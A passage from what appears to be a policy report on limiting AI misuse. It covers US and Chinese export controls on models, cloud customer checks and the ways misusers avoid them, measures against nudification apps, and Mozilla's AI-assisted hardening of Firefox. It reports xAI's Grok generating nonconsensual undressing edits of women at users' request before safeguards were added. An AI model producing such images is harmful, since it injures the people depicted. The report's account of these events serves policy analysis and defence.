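| 26 June | Commerce exempts certain trusted partners that use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

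Before access returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and sends blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, along with computing power to test them. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). A regulator evidently has a great deal of power over a hosted model, because one letter from it can change what every customer gets.

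### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers American export controls. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a certain type of transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. It had never before used one to restrict all foreign nationals worldwide.

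Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers that Commerce cited for its order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is a poor basis for the order because the order also applied to Canadians.

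The main legal dispute is whether a customer who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only if it involves a "release" of the technology or its source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that there is no release, because the customer never sees the model's weights, structure or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. According to Mayer Brown, BIS also found in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

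The Commerce Department could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a foreign developer that trains on enough of a model's answers may gradually acquire the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code, which people write, from object code, which computers run, yet the rule on deemed exports does not cover object code. The comparison is a strong legal argument against treating access as release. In practice, though, distilling a model's abilities may be much easier than reconstructing source code, as Anthropic's complaints about large-scale copying suggest.

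Rozenshtein, who found the government's legal authority plausible, also raised the possibility that a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. That theory might justify blocking particular answers, but the letter restricted all use of both models.

The Commerce Department lifted the requirement a week after the customer sued, without settling whether the department had the power to impose it. Who has to comply is also unclear, according to Tech Policy Press. Many developers argue that the duties should fall mainly on the model's users, because the model stays on computers in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, nevertheless advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

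### Weights that are already public

Sending someone a closed model's weights is a much clearer case, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is probably a release. But American export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so publishing a model puts it largely beyond export law as well as beyond its developer's control.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 kept this distinction. It required licences to export closed weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but did not cover published weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Chris McGuire noted on ChinaTalk that the administration was not enforcing those controls when it introduced its own for Anthropic.

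Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once weights are public, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. The possible chokepoints depend on what developers and users still need:

- Before publication, the developer holds the weights, so a government with authority over the developer can stop the release.
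- After publication, anyone who wants to run a large model still needs chips, which a government can restrict at the point of sale or rental.
- A follower that trains on a closed model's answers needs accounts with that model's host, which can close them.

Restrictions on chips work slowly. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that American chip controls have helped OpenAI and Anthropic stay ahead, although Chinese developers are finding ways around them. Just Security argues that export controls may help for a while but are unlikely to succeed once innovation spreads through open-weight releases. Chip controls also do nothing about models that people have already downloaded.

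### China's draft controls

China has authority over Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, which publish some of the strongest open-weight models, so it could act before publication. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of exports that China bans or restricts. The official notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), counts 23 AI technologies among them. (MOFCOM is the commerce ministry.)

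EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that China has proposed banning exports of AI technology for writing or altering malicious code and restricting exports of AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities. China's Ministry of Commerce cites attacks on critical infrastructure as one reason but also calls the revision routine.

The Chinese draft treats hosted access very differently from the American letter:

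| Transaction | US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner uses a hosted model | Licence required | Not an export |
| A developer sends an unpublished model abroad | Licence required | Controlled if it contains listed technology |
| Someone downloads weights that are already public | Outside the letter | Outside the controls |

China's treatment of hosted access makes more sense for preventing misuse, because a Chinese host can still monitor its foreign customers but not a company that receives the model itself. However, the controls exempt public technology, so they would not restrict GLM-5.3, which anyone could already download.

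The draft is less clear about future releases. AsiaOne reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that some releases would still need permission. Officials would also have to decide which models contain technology for writing malicious code. That could be difficult, because in Moonshot AI's results, K3.1 Pro kept most of its gain in exploit-writing after security data was removed.

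The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final list appears to have followed. In the meantime, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. They must also register if a foreign party takes control of the technology.

A strict Chinese rule could lengthen the adaptation buffer considerably. In Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed frontier by 64 days and the American model Amazon Ergo trailed it by 175. Under Commey's assumption about defenders, a team that needs three months on average has a 50% chance of finishing in 64 days and an 85% chance in 175. For a team that needs two years on average, the chances are 8% and 21%. These lags measure general capability, so the time gained could differ for a particular hacking skill. Developers in other countries could also publish equally good models.

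### Cloud companies as intermediaries

After publication, a government can still act through the companies that rent out chips. Heim and co-authors develop this idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes four roles for them:

| Role | What the cloud company does |
|---|---|
| Securer | Protects its chips and its customers' models from theft and sabotage |
| Record keeper | Records who its customers are and how much computing power they use |
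| Verifier | Checks whether a customer's activity matches what the customer has declared |
| Enforcer | Limits or ends service to a customer who breaks the rules |

Suppose a customer says it is making small changes to an existing model, but rents 10,000 chips for 100 days. The company can estimate the computation from its billing records:

operations = chips × seconds × useful operations per chip per second.

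If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Patterns in power use and network traffic can help distinguish training from inference. Heim and co-authors argue that cloud companies can therefore learn a lot about large projects without reading their customers' data.

The method is much less useful against someone who runs a published model. Hyperstack runs Kimi K3 on 32 older chips. At the same rate, those chips perform about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations a day and would need about 25 years to reach the EU threshold. A rule that covers only enormous training runs would not apply to an attacker who rents that cluster for a week.

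### The customer-check rule and the remote-access bill

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a "know your customer" rule for American cloud companies, similar to the checks that banks make. Cloud companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and record details such as their address, source of payment and IP addresses. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to make the same checks. Cloud companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

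The proposal's identity checks were based on an order Donald Trump issued in January 2021, at the end of his first term. Its provisions on reporting AI training were based on Joe Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce took comments on the proposal until April 2024 but had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

The proposed rule would have been better suited to preventing misuse than a threshold for training, because its identity checks applied however much computing power a customer used. But it covered only foreign customers, so an American criminal would have had to show only that they were American.

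American export controls can stop a company from shipping an advanced chip to China, but they have generally not stopped a Chinese company from renting the same chip in another country. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026. The bill was still pending in Congress on 30 June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

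The bill could also give BIS clearer authority over hosted models than it had in June. How much it helped prevent misuse would depend on the conditions BIS attached. A rule aimed at Chinese AI companies might require checks on large foreign customers but do nothing about a small criminal group elsewhere.

### What a cloud company or host can see

A company that rents out chips sees less of what its customers do than a host that sells a model's answers:

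| Information | Company renting out chips | Host of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays, and from which internet address | Usually | Usually |
| Amount of use | Chips and hours | Tokens |
| Which model the customer runs | Often only a guess | Yes |
| Requests and answers | Normally no | Yes, while processing them |
| What the customer does with an answer | Only what leaves its own network | Normally no |

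A company renting out chips may struggle to tell a criminal running GLM-5.3 from a law firm running it to search contracts. The company may notice an attack if the traffic comes from its own network, for example when a rented machine starts probing thousands of outside computers. But a careful attacker can run the model on one company's computers and send the attack from another's.

A host of open-weight models can filter requests, keep records and ban customers as Anthropic does, but it has less reason to, because a customer who dislikes the filters can switch to another host of the same model within minutes. Some hosts also promise to delete requests immediately, which leaves them no records to search. Narayanan and Kapoor propose legally requiring every large host to monitor for misuse. This would keep careful hosts from losing customers to careless ones in the same country.

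Websites that host model weights can also delete copies modified to no longer refuse harmful requests, or require an account to download weights. Neither measure stops someone who already has the file, but casual misusers may give up if they can't find a ready-made version.

Privacy limits how closely cloud companies can monitor their customers. A hospital may rent chips to run an open-weight model so that no outside company reads its patients' records. Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory while processing it, so the cloud company can't read it. Forcing cloud companies to inspect everything would end that protection and create large collections of sensitive text for hackers to steal.

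A narrower rule would protect privacy better. Cloud companies could verify the identity of anyone renting more than a certain number of chips and record how much they use, without inspecting the content unless a court ordered it. Hosts could run automatic filters on every request but store only the ones that looked dangerous. Small customers, including journalists and activists with good reasons to stay anonymous, could still rent a single chip without identifying themselves, but so could small-scale misusers.

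### Ways around the checks

A misuser can avoid these checks in at least four ways:

| Way around | Who can use it | What could still help |
|---|---|---|
| Private hardware | Anyone who can afford suitable computers | Little at the cloud level |
| A small model | Almost anyone, for tasks a small model can do | Little at the cloud level |
| A foreign cloud company | Anyone who can pay it | Similar rules in other countries |
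| A stolen account | Criminals with stolen passwords | Alerts about unusual use or spending |

Private hardware and small models set the firmest limit, so customer checks are best suited to campaigns that need many agents at once.

Someone using a stolen account passes an identity check, so the account's behaviour is a better sign of misuse. If a small business that has never rented an AI chip starts a $64-an-hour cluster at night, the cloud company should call, and a spending limit would stop the cluster even if nobody answered. The business owner also wants this protection, because they would otherwise get the bill.

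The gap left by foreign clouds is the easiest for governments to narrow. The formula for safety leverage gives an idea of how much this could help. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies' checks cover half of the misusers who need rented chips and stop 80% of their attempts, but 70% of these misusers can switch to a foreign supplier. The checks would prevent 12% of the harm (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3). If companies in other countries adopted the same checks, coverage might rise to 80% and the share who could switch might fall to 40%. The checks would then prevent about 38% of the harm (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6), more than three times as much, while still stopping 80% of the attempts they cover.

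### Three policies for open weights

The June shutdown strengthened the case for building more open-weight models in the United States. Lawfare describes a loss of trust among AI users worldwide, and notes that the American defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". A company that fears another shutdown will want a model that nobody can withdraw. If the best such model is Chinese, the company will probably use it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for more American open-weight models.

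A well-tested domestic model would help honest users such as the German retailer, who need good documentation and resistance to hijacking. It would do little to stop criminals, who can pick whichever model refuses least. It could even increase misuse if it were more capable than the best foreign model. That risk was probably small with Amazon Ergo because it was far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A legal safe harbour would protect developers from some lawsuits over what other people do with their model weights, if the developers had taken certain precautions. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers a similar defence in some injury cases if an approved private body had certified their model. Supporters of safe harbours argue that unlimited liability would drive out careful developers, who have money to lose, and leave the field to anonymous or foreign ones. A safe harbour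 also rewards developers for testing their models before release.

The weakness of protecting developers from lawsuits if they take required precautions is that those precautions can go out of date, as the hacking part of OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss did within a year. A developer that had passed such a test would still be protected, and people harmed by a modified copy of its model might find nobody else to sue. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring new tests for each release and denying protection to developers who hide bad results.

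The strongest proposal is to ban publishing dangerous models. Tech Policy Press argues that a mandatory safety review means little unless models that fail it are banned, including open-weight ones. It quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the models anyway. The article compares his objection to the argument that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have them.

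The comparison is only partly convincing. An imperfect ban can still reduce harm, because large hosts would obey it and many casual misusers would not try to evade it. But someone has to make and deliver every gun, whereas a single uploader can supply a model to the whole world. A ban would therefore have to take effect before the first release, in every country with a developer capable of building such a model.

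Such an agreement looks somewhat more likely than it did. Lawfare rejects a common American assumption that the United States cannot risk regulating AI because China will not. China's October draft is further evidence against that assumption, although its exemption for published technology leaves a large gap. AsiaOne reports that the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, with a channel for reporting incidents. They could use the dialogue to agree on which abilities developers must test for before publishing weights.

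## Nudification apps: what worked after image models became freely available

Nudification apps turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nude pictures. Many run on image models that anyone has been able to download since 2022, so developers can no longer withhold the ability, and a ban on publishing new models would come too late. Governments and companies have had to target the services the apps rely on, such as app stores, advertising, web hosting and payments. Their attempts are probably the longest record of what anyone other than developers can do once a harmful AI capability is freely available.

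### From open models to paid websites

People made fake pornography of celebrities before these image models existed, but it took technical skill and plenty of footage. The publication Indicator, which investigates online deception, reports in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* that this changed in 2023, when a single photo and an internet connection became enough to target anyone.

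Developers train image models such as Stable Diffusion on huge collections of captioned pictures from the web. These collections include pornography, so the models learn what unclothed bodies look like, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). The operator of a nudification service can download such a model, run it on a server and put a simple website in front of it. A customer uploads a photo, gets a few pictures free and then buys credits, often for $1 or less per picture. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 nudification services built on open models.

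Other users customise a model themselves. With a technique called low-rank adaptation, they train a small add-on on a handful of photographs so that the model can reproduce one person's face or body. Researchers have found nearly 35,000 customised models of real people available for download since late 2022. Some users follow free guides and do everything on their own computers, without dealing with a host or a payment company.

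### How large the trade is

Several organisations have counted visits to nudification websites, each using a different list of sites. The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn* gives a figure for 2024, and Mantzarlis's *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) gives the newest figure.

| Period | What the figure covers | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
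| One month in 2023 | Visitors to 34 services | 24 million | Graphika, cited by ISD |
| January to June 2024 | Visits to 16 sites | 200 million, or 33 million a month | The Decoder |
| October 2025 | Visits to ten leading sites | Over 10 million | Indicator |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | Monthly visitors to 181 sites | 40 million | ISD |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Visits to the ten largest of those 181 | 161 million, or 54 million a month | ISD |
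| October 2026 | Visits to the ten most-visited sites | 38 million | Mantzarlis |

These figures do not form a trend. ISD included face-swapping and photo-editing sites without proper safeguards, which may explain why its top ten drew five times as many visits as Indicator's. The closest to a like-for-like comparison is Indicator's finding that visits to ten leading sites rose 4% in the six months to October 2025. Visits to Clothoff, one of the best-known services, more than doubled over roughly the same period, to 1.98 million a month.

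Revenue estimates are rougher. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an Indicator estimate of over $36 million for the nudification economy. Figures on victims come from one-off surveys. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*, in a survey by the child-safety organisation Thorn, 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with fake nudes, and UNICEF estimates that up to 1.2 million children in 11 countries have been victims.

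### App stores, advertisements and search

In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. ISD reports that these apps had reached 705 million downloads and brought in $117 million. Both companies then deleted most of them. ISD's searches for common terms still found numerous nudification apps in March but none in June.

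This is one of the few before-and-after comparisons, and it suggests that a casual user is now much less likely to come across such an app. It does not show how far downloads fell. The 705 million probably includes many people who used photo editors and face-swappers harmlessly, and a keyword search misses apps that never mention undressing. In November 2025, the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) found no apps in either store made specifically for nude pictures. Two months later, the watchdog found about a hundred listings that could produce them.

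Efforts to restrict advertising have a worse record. Meta promised a crackdown in June 2025 and sued one provider, but Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudification tools on Meta's platforms that year, at least 9,156 of them after 10 September. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* found at least 4,431 more from 4 December onwards. Some led to services that never delivered the pictures, so some of the advertisers were evidently scammers.

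Even a complete advertising ban might not reduce use by much. ISD estimated how visitors reached the ten largest sites:

| Route | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Typing the address or using a bookmark | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertisements | 2.7% |

Display advertisements account for at least 2.7% of visits, since some people who type the address may have first seen an advertisement. Search engines still bring in about nine times as many visits as display advertisements. Google pledged in 2024 to remove or bury links to nudification sites, but The Fuller Project reports that a Danish organisation found it lagging behind. ISD found links to such tools on the first page of results from Google, Bing and Yahoo. When ISD asked six chatbots for a list of nudification apps, all refused, including Google's Gemini.

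### Web hosts, sign-in services and payments

Most nudification sites depend on a few large companies. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* examined 85 sites in 2025. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. In ISD's larger sample from March 2026, 104 of 181 sites used Cloudflare. Mantzarlis found that leading sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google in December 2026. ISD saw no sign that these companies knew what the sites were doing, but Indicator had already published its findings in 2025.

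Losing one supplier can help shut down a major site. MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for deepfake pornography, had over 650,000 users when it closed in May 2025. Its operators said that a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently and that they had lost data. Indicator still counted the closure as progress late that year. The data loss may have mattered as much as the provider's withdrawal, since an operator with a backup can move to another provider.

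Many operators prepare for such a move. ISD examined 28 busy sites and found at least 12 groups of sites under common control, with some sites apparently kept as spares. The messaging service Telegram hosts bots that make the pictures. Their descriptions often list where users can go if Telegram removes the bots, and replacements appear quickly. Closed services do return under new names, but there seems to be no count of how many.

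Payment companies have had more effect, though part of that effect was to move the trade elsewhere. Civitai is a website where people share image models and can offer money for pictures they want. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models made to reproduce real people. Users then organised to save over 5,000 of these models and re-upload them to Hugging Face. Researchers had counted nearly 35,000, about seven times as many, so the ban may have made many models harder to find.

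Hugging Face's rules also forbid nonconsensual sexual images. But the research group AI Forensics found that only 3% of the tools it examined on Hugging Face checked their own output, according to The Next Web's report on the group's July 2026 audit. The pressure on Civitai therefore moved models to a site with similar rules and little enforcement.

Nudification services have found ways around card companies. Some show a familiar card checkout that converts the payment into cryptocurrency. At least four of the 28 sites accept Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores. One site recruits people to take payments through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo, promising them $1,000 to $5,000 a month. These workarounds cost operators money and probably deter some customers, but nobody has published how many give up at the checkout.

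### San Francisco's lawsuit

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited nudification sites under state and federal laws on deepfake pornography and child abuse images, and under California's unfair competition law. ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites* reports that his office traced operators partly through the companies that provided their search and payment services. Some companies that register web addresses also helped take sites down.

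By June 2025, ten sites were offline or unavailable in California (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). One company, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again. By the following February, the total had reached 11, with two settlements (Mantzarlis, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026). The city attorney's office was still trying to serve papers on one defendant 18 months after filing the suit.

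The case removed particular sites and gave a few owners a reason to stop, but it did not noticeably shrink the trade, since visits to Indicator's ten leading sites kept rising slightly during 2025. A site can also block Californians and keep the rest of its customers. Orders in other places have the same weakness if they apply only locally. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority banned Clothoff from processing Italians' personal data (MLex, *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data*, 2025). Clothoff had 1.98 million visits worldwide that month.

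### Removing pictures after someone has made them

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 applies once images have been published. It requires platforms to let people report intimate images posted without their consent, including deepfakes, and to remove them and any copies within 48 hours. Victims can report a platform that fails to do so to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, according to its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). In May 2026, Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

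Quick removal limits how many people see a picture, and a fixed deadline gives victims something to enforce. But the Act does not stop anyone from making the picture, and a victim cannot report one shared in a private chat she never sees. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* found ten nudification services with a presence on mainstream platforms in the two weeks after the Act passed. The FTC has not published figures showing whether pictures are now removed faster.

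Search results can also outlast a closed site. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found manipulated sexual images of eight women still online. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from sites that had gone offline, for instance because authorities had seized them. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to automatically drop every result from a seized site. They also note that the EU, unlike the United States and the United Kingdom, has no fixed deadline for removal.

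### Grok: a host that could act

The largest scandal involved a hosted model, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers requests on the social network X and could edit pictures that other people had posted. From late December 2025, users replied to women's photos by asking Grok to undress or humiliate the women, and the results appeared publicly. Euronews' *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (2026) puts the number of nonconsensual images in the millions. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blamed users for their prompts.

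On 9 January 2026, the company limited the feature to paying users. Five days later, it added safeguards against undressing edits. ISD found over 428,000 posts made between November and the start of April that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most were made from late December to 11 January. The number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and Grok appeared to have stopped complying.

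No other measure in this history had such a clear effect so quickly. Because xAI hosted the model, one change reached every user at once. But the company had the same power in December, when it let the feature run, and used it only after a public outcry. By limiting the feature to subscribers, it also kept selling it for five days.

The fall in requests overstates the reduction in harm if some users switched to nudification sites. Probably not all of them did, because using Grok took one public reply on a site where they already had accounts, and part of the appeal for abusers was that the victim and her followers would see the result. ISD also found pictures from December still online in late March, so changing the model did not remove the pictures it had already made.

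### The EU ban

On 2 December 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

According to the law's recitals (EU, 2026), the ban forbids providers from offering a system intended for nudification. They also may not offer a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatably produces nudified pictures, unless it has reasonable safeguards. Offering Grok as it worked in early January would probably have broken this second rule. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so a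 pupil who makes such a picture of a classmate is a matter for criminal law.

The law makes some allowance for open-weight models. Safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them that need no "significant technical modification", and the corrections a provider must make depend partly on how it released the model. According to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, anyone who strips the safeguards from an open model is responsible for the result as a new system. Responsibility therefore depends on what the person changed, rather than on computing power, as under the one-third rule for model providers. AlgorithmWatch (2026) had argued for restraint here, because nobody can guarantee that users will never bypass a safeguard.

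National authorities enforce the EU ban. Germany's network regulator has received more than 40 new positions for its AI duties. Austria had still not named an authority when the ban began, according to the Austrian Green party's statement *9 von 10 der größten Nudify-Plattformen trotz EU-Verbot weiter online* (Grüne, 2026). On the first day, Mantzarlis found nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites still accessible in Germany and Italy. The tenth, apparently gone, was under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

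Mantzarlis also uploaded a realistic picture of a person who does not exist to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. Many sites rely on customers ticking a box to confirm consent. The test cannot prove that these sites broke the law, because no real person was involved, but a site that never checks who is in a picture has little way to confirm that the person agreed. At least two sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, so pressure on closed developers would not have affected them.

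One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the ban's possible reach is already clear. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their total. If all ten blocked EU visitors and nobody got around the block, they would lose that sixth. If half of those visitors switched to another service, use would fall by about 8%. Shutting down the operators would reduce use much more than blocking visitors, but ISD found that the companies behind these sites were registered in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles.

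The ban applies to providers and deployers, so it puts no direct duty on a site's web host or payment company. The Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information on how they prevent the spread of these tools. Shultz and colleagues propose going further by placing legal duties on app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars.

In Britain, it has been a crime since 6 February 2026 to make a nudified picture of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to make one. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April, also makes it a crime to supply nudification tools and sets a 48-hour deadline for removals. At the start of April, ISD could still open 163 of the 181 sites it studied from the UK, and only two checked visitors' ages properly. Ministers also plan guidance for internet providers on blocking sites that refuse to comply, according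 to Digital Watch's *Italy orders Amazon to stop processing sensitive employee data after privacy ruling*.

### What reduced use and what moved it

The change to Grok almost certainly reduced use, and the app stores' removals probably did too. Both made the tools harder to get for people who had put little effort into finding them. The pressure on Civitai mostly moved models to other sites. San Francisco's lawsuit closed some businesses, but others kept their customers.

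Hosts, search engines and sign-in services have leverage but have mostly not tried to use it. Cloudflare served more than half of the sites ISD studied, and unpaid search supplied a quarter of the visits to the largest ones. If several of these companies took sustained action together, operators would have to move hosting, sign-in and payments at the same time and would be harder to find afterwards. ISD warns that one-off removals achieve little, because modern web software lets an operator set up again quickly.

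Better evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. Researchers could study the EU ban by comparing whether visits to the same sites, over the same months, fall faster from Europe than from elsewhere. They would also need to count new sites and allow for Europeans who disguise their location. App stores could publish downloads before and after a removal. Repeating the surveys of teenagers every year would matter most, because a fall in website visits would not reduce the harm if people now made the pictures on home computers.

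### Harms that need only one success

Each fake picture harms a particular person, so preventing a third of them prevents roughly a third of the harm. This makes partial measures worthwhile. For a harm such as an engineered epidemic, one success could be a catastrophe, and the calculation changes. If *N* people each have an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is

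1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a measure halves the number of people who try:

| People who try | Chance that each succeeds | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 99.4% |
| 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 92.3% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 4.9% |

In the first pair, halving the attempts halves the average number of successes but barely changes the chance of a catastrophe. In the second pair, where success is rare, it cuts that chance almost in half. Obstacles that stop only some people therefore still help prevent a catastrophe, as long as success remains unlikely for everyone else.

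Like the formula for safety leverage, this calculation counts everyone equally, so it overstates the value of measures that mainly stop people with little skill or patience. The actions of Apple, Civitai and San Francisco have not affected users who already run image models at home by following free guides. Someone planning a biological attack would more likely resemble these users than the people who typed a request to Grok.

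## Firefox: repairing software before attackers have the same models

Repairing software is one of the best uses of an adaptation buffer, because a repair works whichever model the attacker has. Firefox is a good test of whether defenders can finish repairs in time. Mozilla, the non-profit that maintains the browser, got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Six months later, researchers attacked Firefox with GLM-5.3, which anyone can download.

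### From 22 flaws to 423 repairs

Anthropic first had an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, search Firefox's code for unknown flaws. It reported one after 20 minutes. By the time Anthropic's researchers had checked that flaw and sent it to Mozilla, Claude had found 50 more inputs that made the program crash. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk, without checking each case. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude searched nearly 6,000 files, which led to 112 reports. In two weeks it found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025.

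Mozilla then built its own search system and later ran it with Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the company fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts the total for the 14 months before April at about 420, which fits Mozilla's monthly figures.

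Mythos Preview did not find all of them:

| How people found the bugs fixed in April | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Other methods, such as feeding the browser random input | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total. The remaining 115 or so would still have made April a record month, so Mozilla could have made some of this progress without special access.

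Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs in Firefox 150 as high-severity, but few of them would by themselves let an attacker take over a computer. Firefox confines each website in a sandbox, so attackers usually have to combine several flaws. Mozilla bases the rating on the kind of crash a bug causes and does not build exploits to confirm the danger.

### How a suspected bug becomes a repair

Mozilla's system handles a bug in six steps:

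1. Engineers and automated signals choose a file that is likely to contain flaws.
2. A model on a temporary virtual machine studies the file and writes a test that should trigger a suspected flaw.
3. The machine runs the test. If nothing goes wrong, the model revises its idea or drops it.
4. Mozilla removes duplicates and judges how serious each remaining bug is.
5. Engineers write a repair, and colleagues review and test it.
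6. Release managers put the repair into a new version of Firefox.

The third step made the system practical. In Mozilla's earlier experiments, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read code without running it and raised too many false alarms. Until recently, maintainers of open-source projects mostly considered AI bug reports a nuisance, because a plausible but wrong report takes seconds to produce and much longer to disprove.

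Mozilla could run many searches at once, but the later steps limited the pace because people still had to repair every confirmed bug. More than 100 people contributed code, and others sorted reports, tested repairs and managed releases, work that Mozilla describes as months of long days.

Whoever finds a flaw can take over some of this work. Mozilla's engineers told Anthropic that they trusted its reports because each came with a minimal test, a detailed demonstration of the flaw and a proposed repair. Software can also check that a proposed repair stops the original test from triggering the flaw and that the program's other functions still work. Ben Asher and colleagues still advise maintainers to review AI-written repairs as strictly as any others.

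One volunteer could not have kept up with Anthropic's 112 reports. If each took two hours to assess, assessing them all would take nearly six weeks of full-time work, before any repairs began.

### A published repair reveals the flaw

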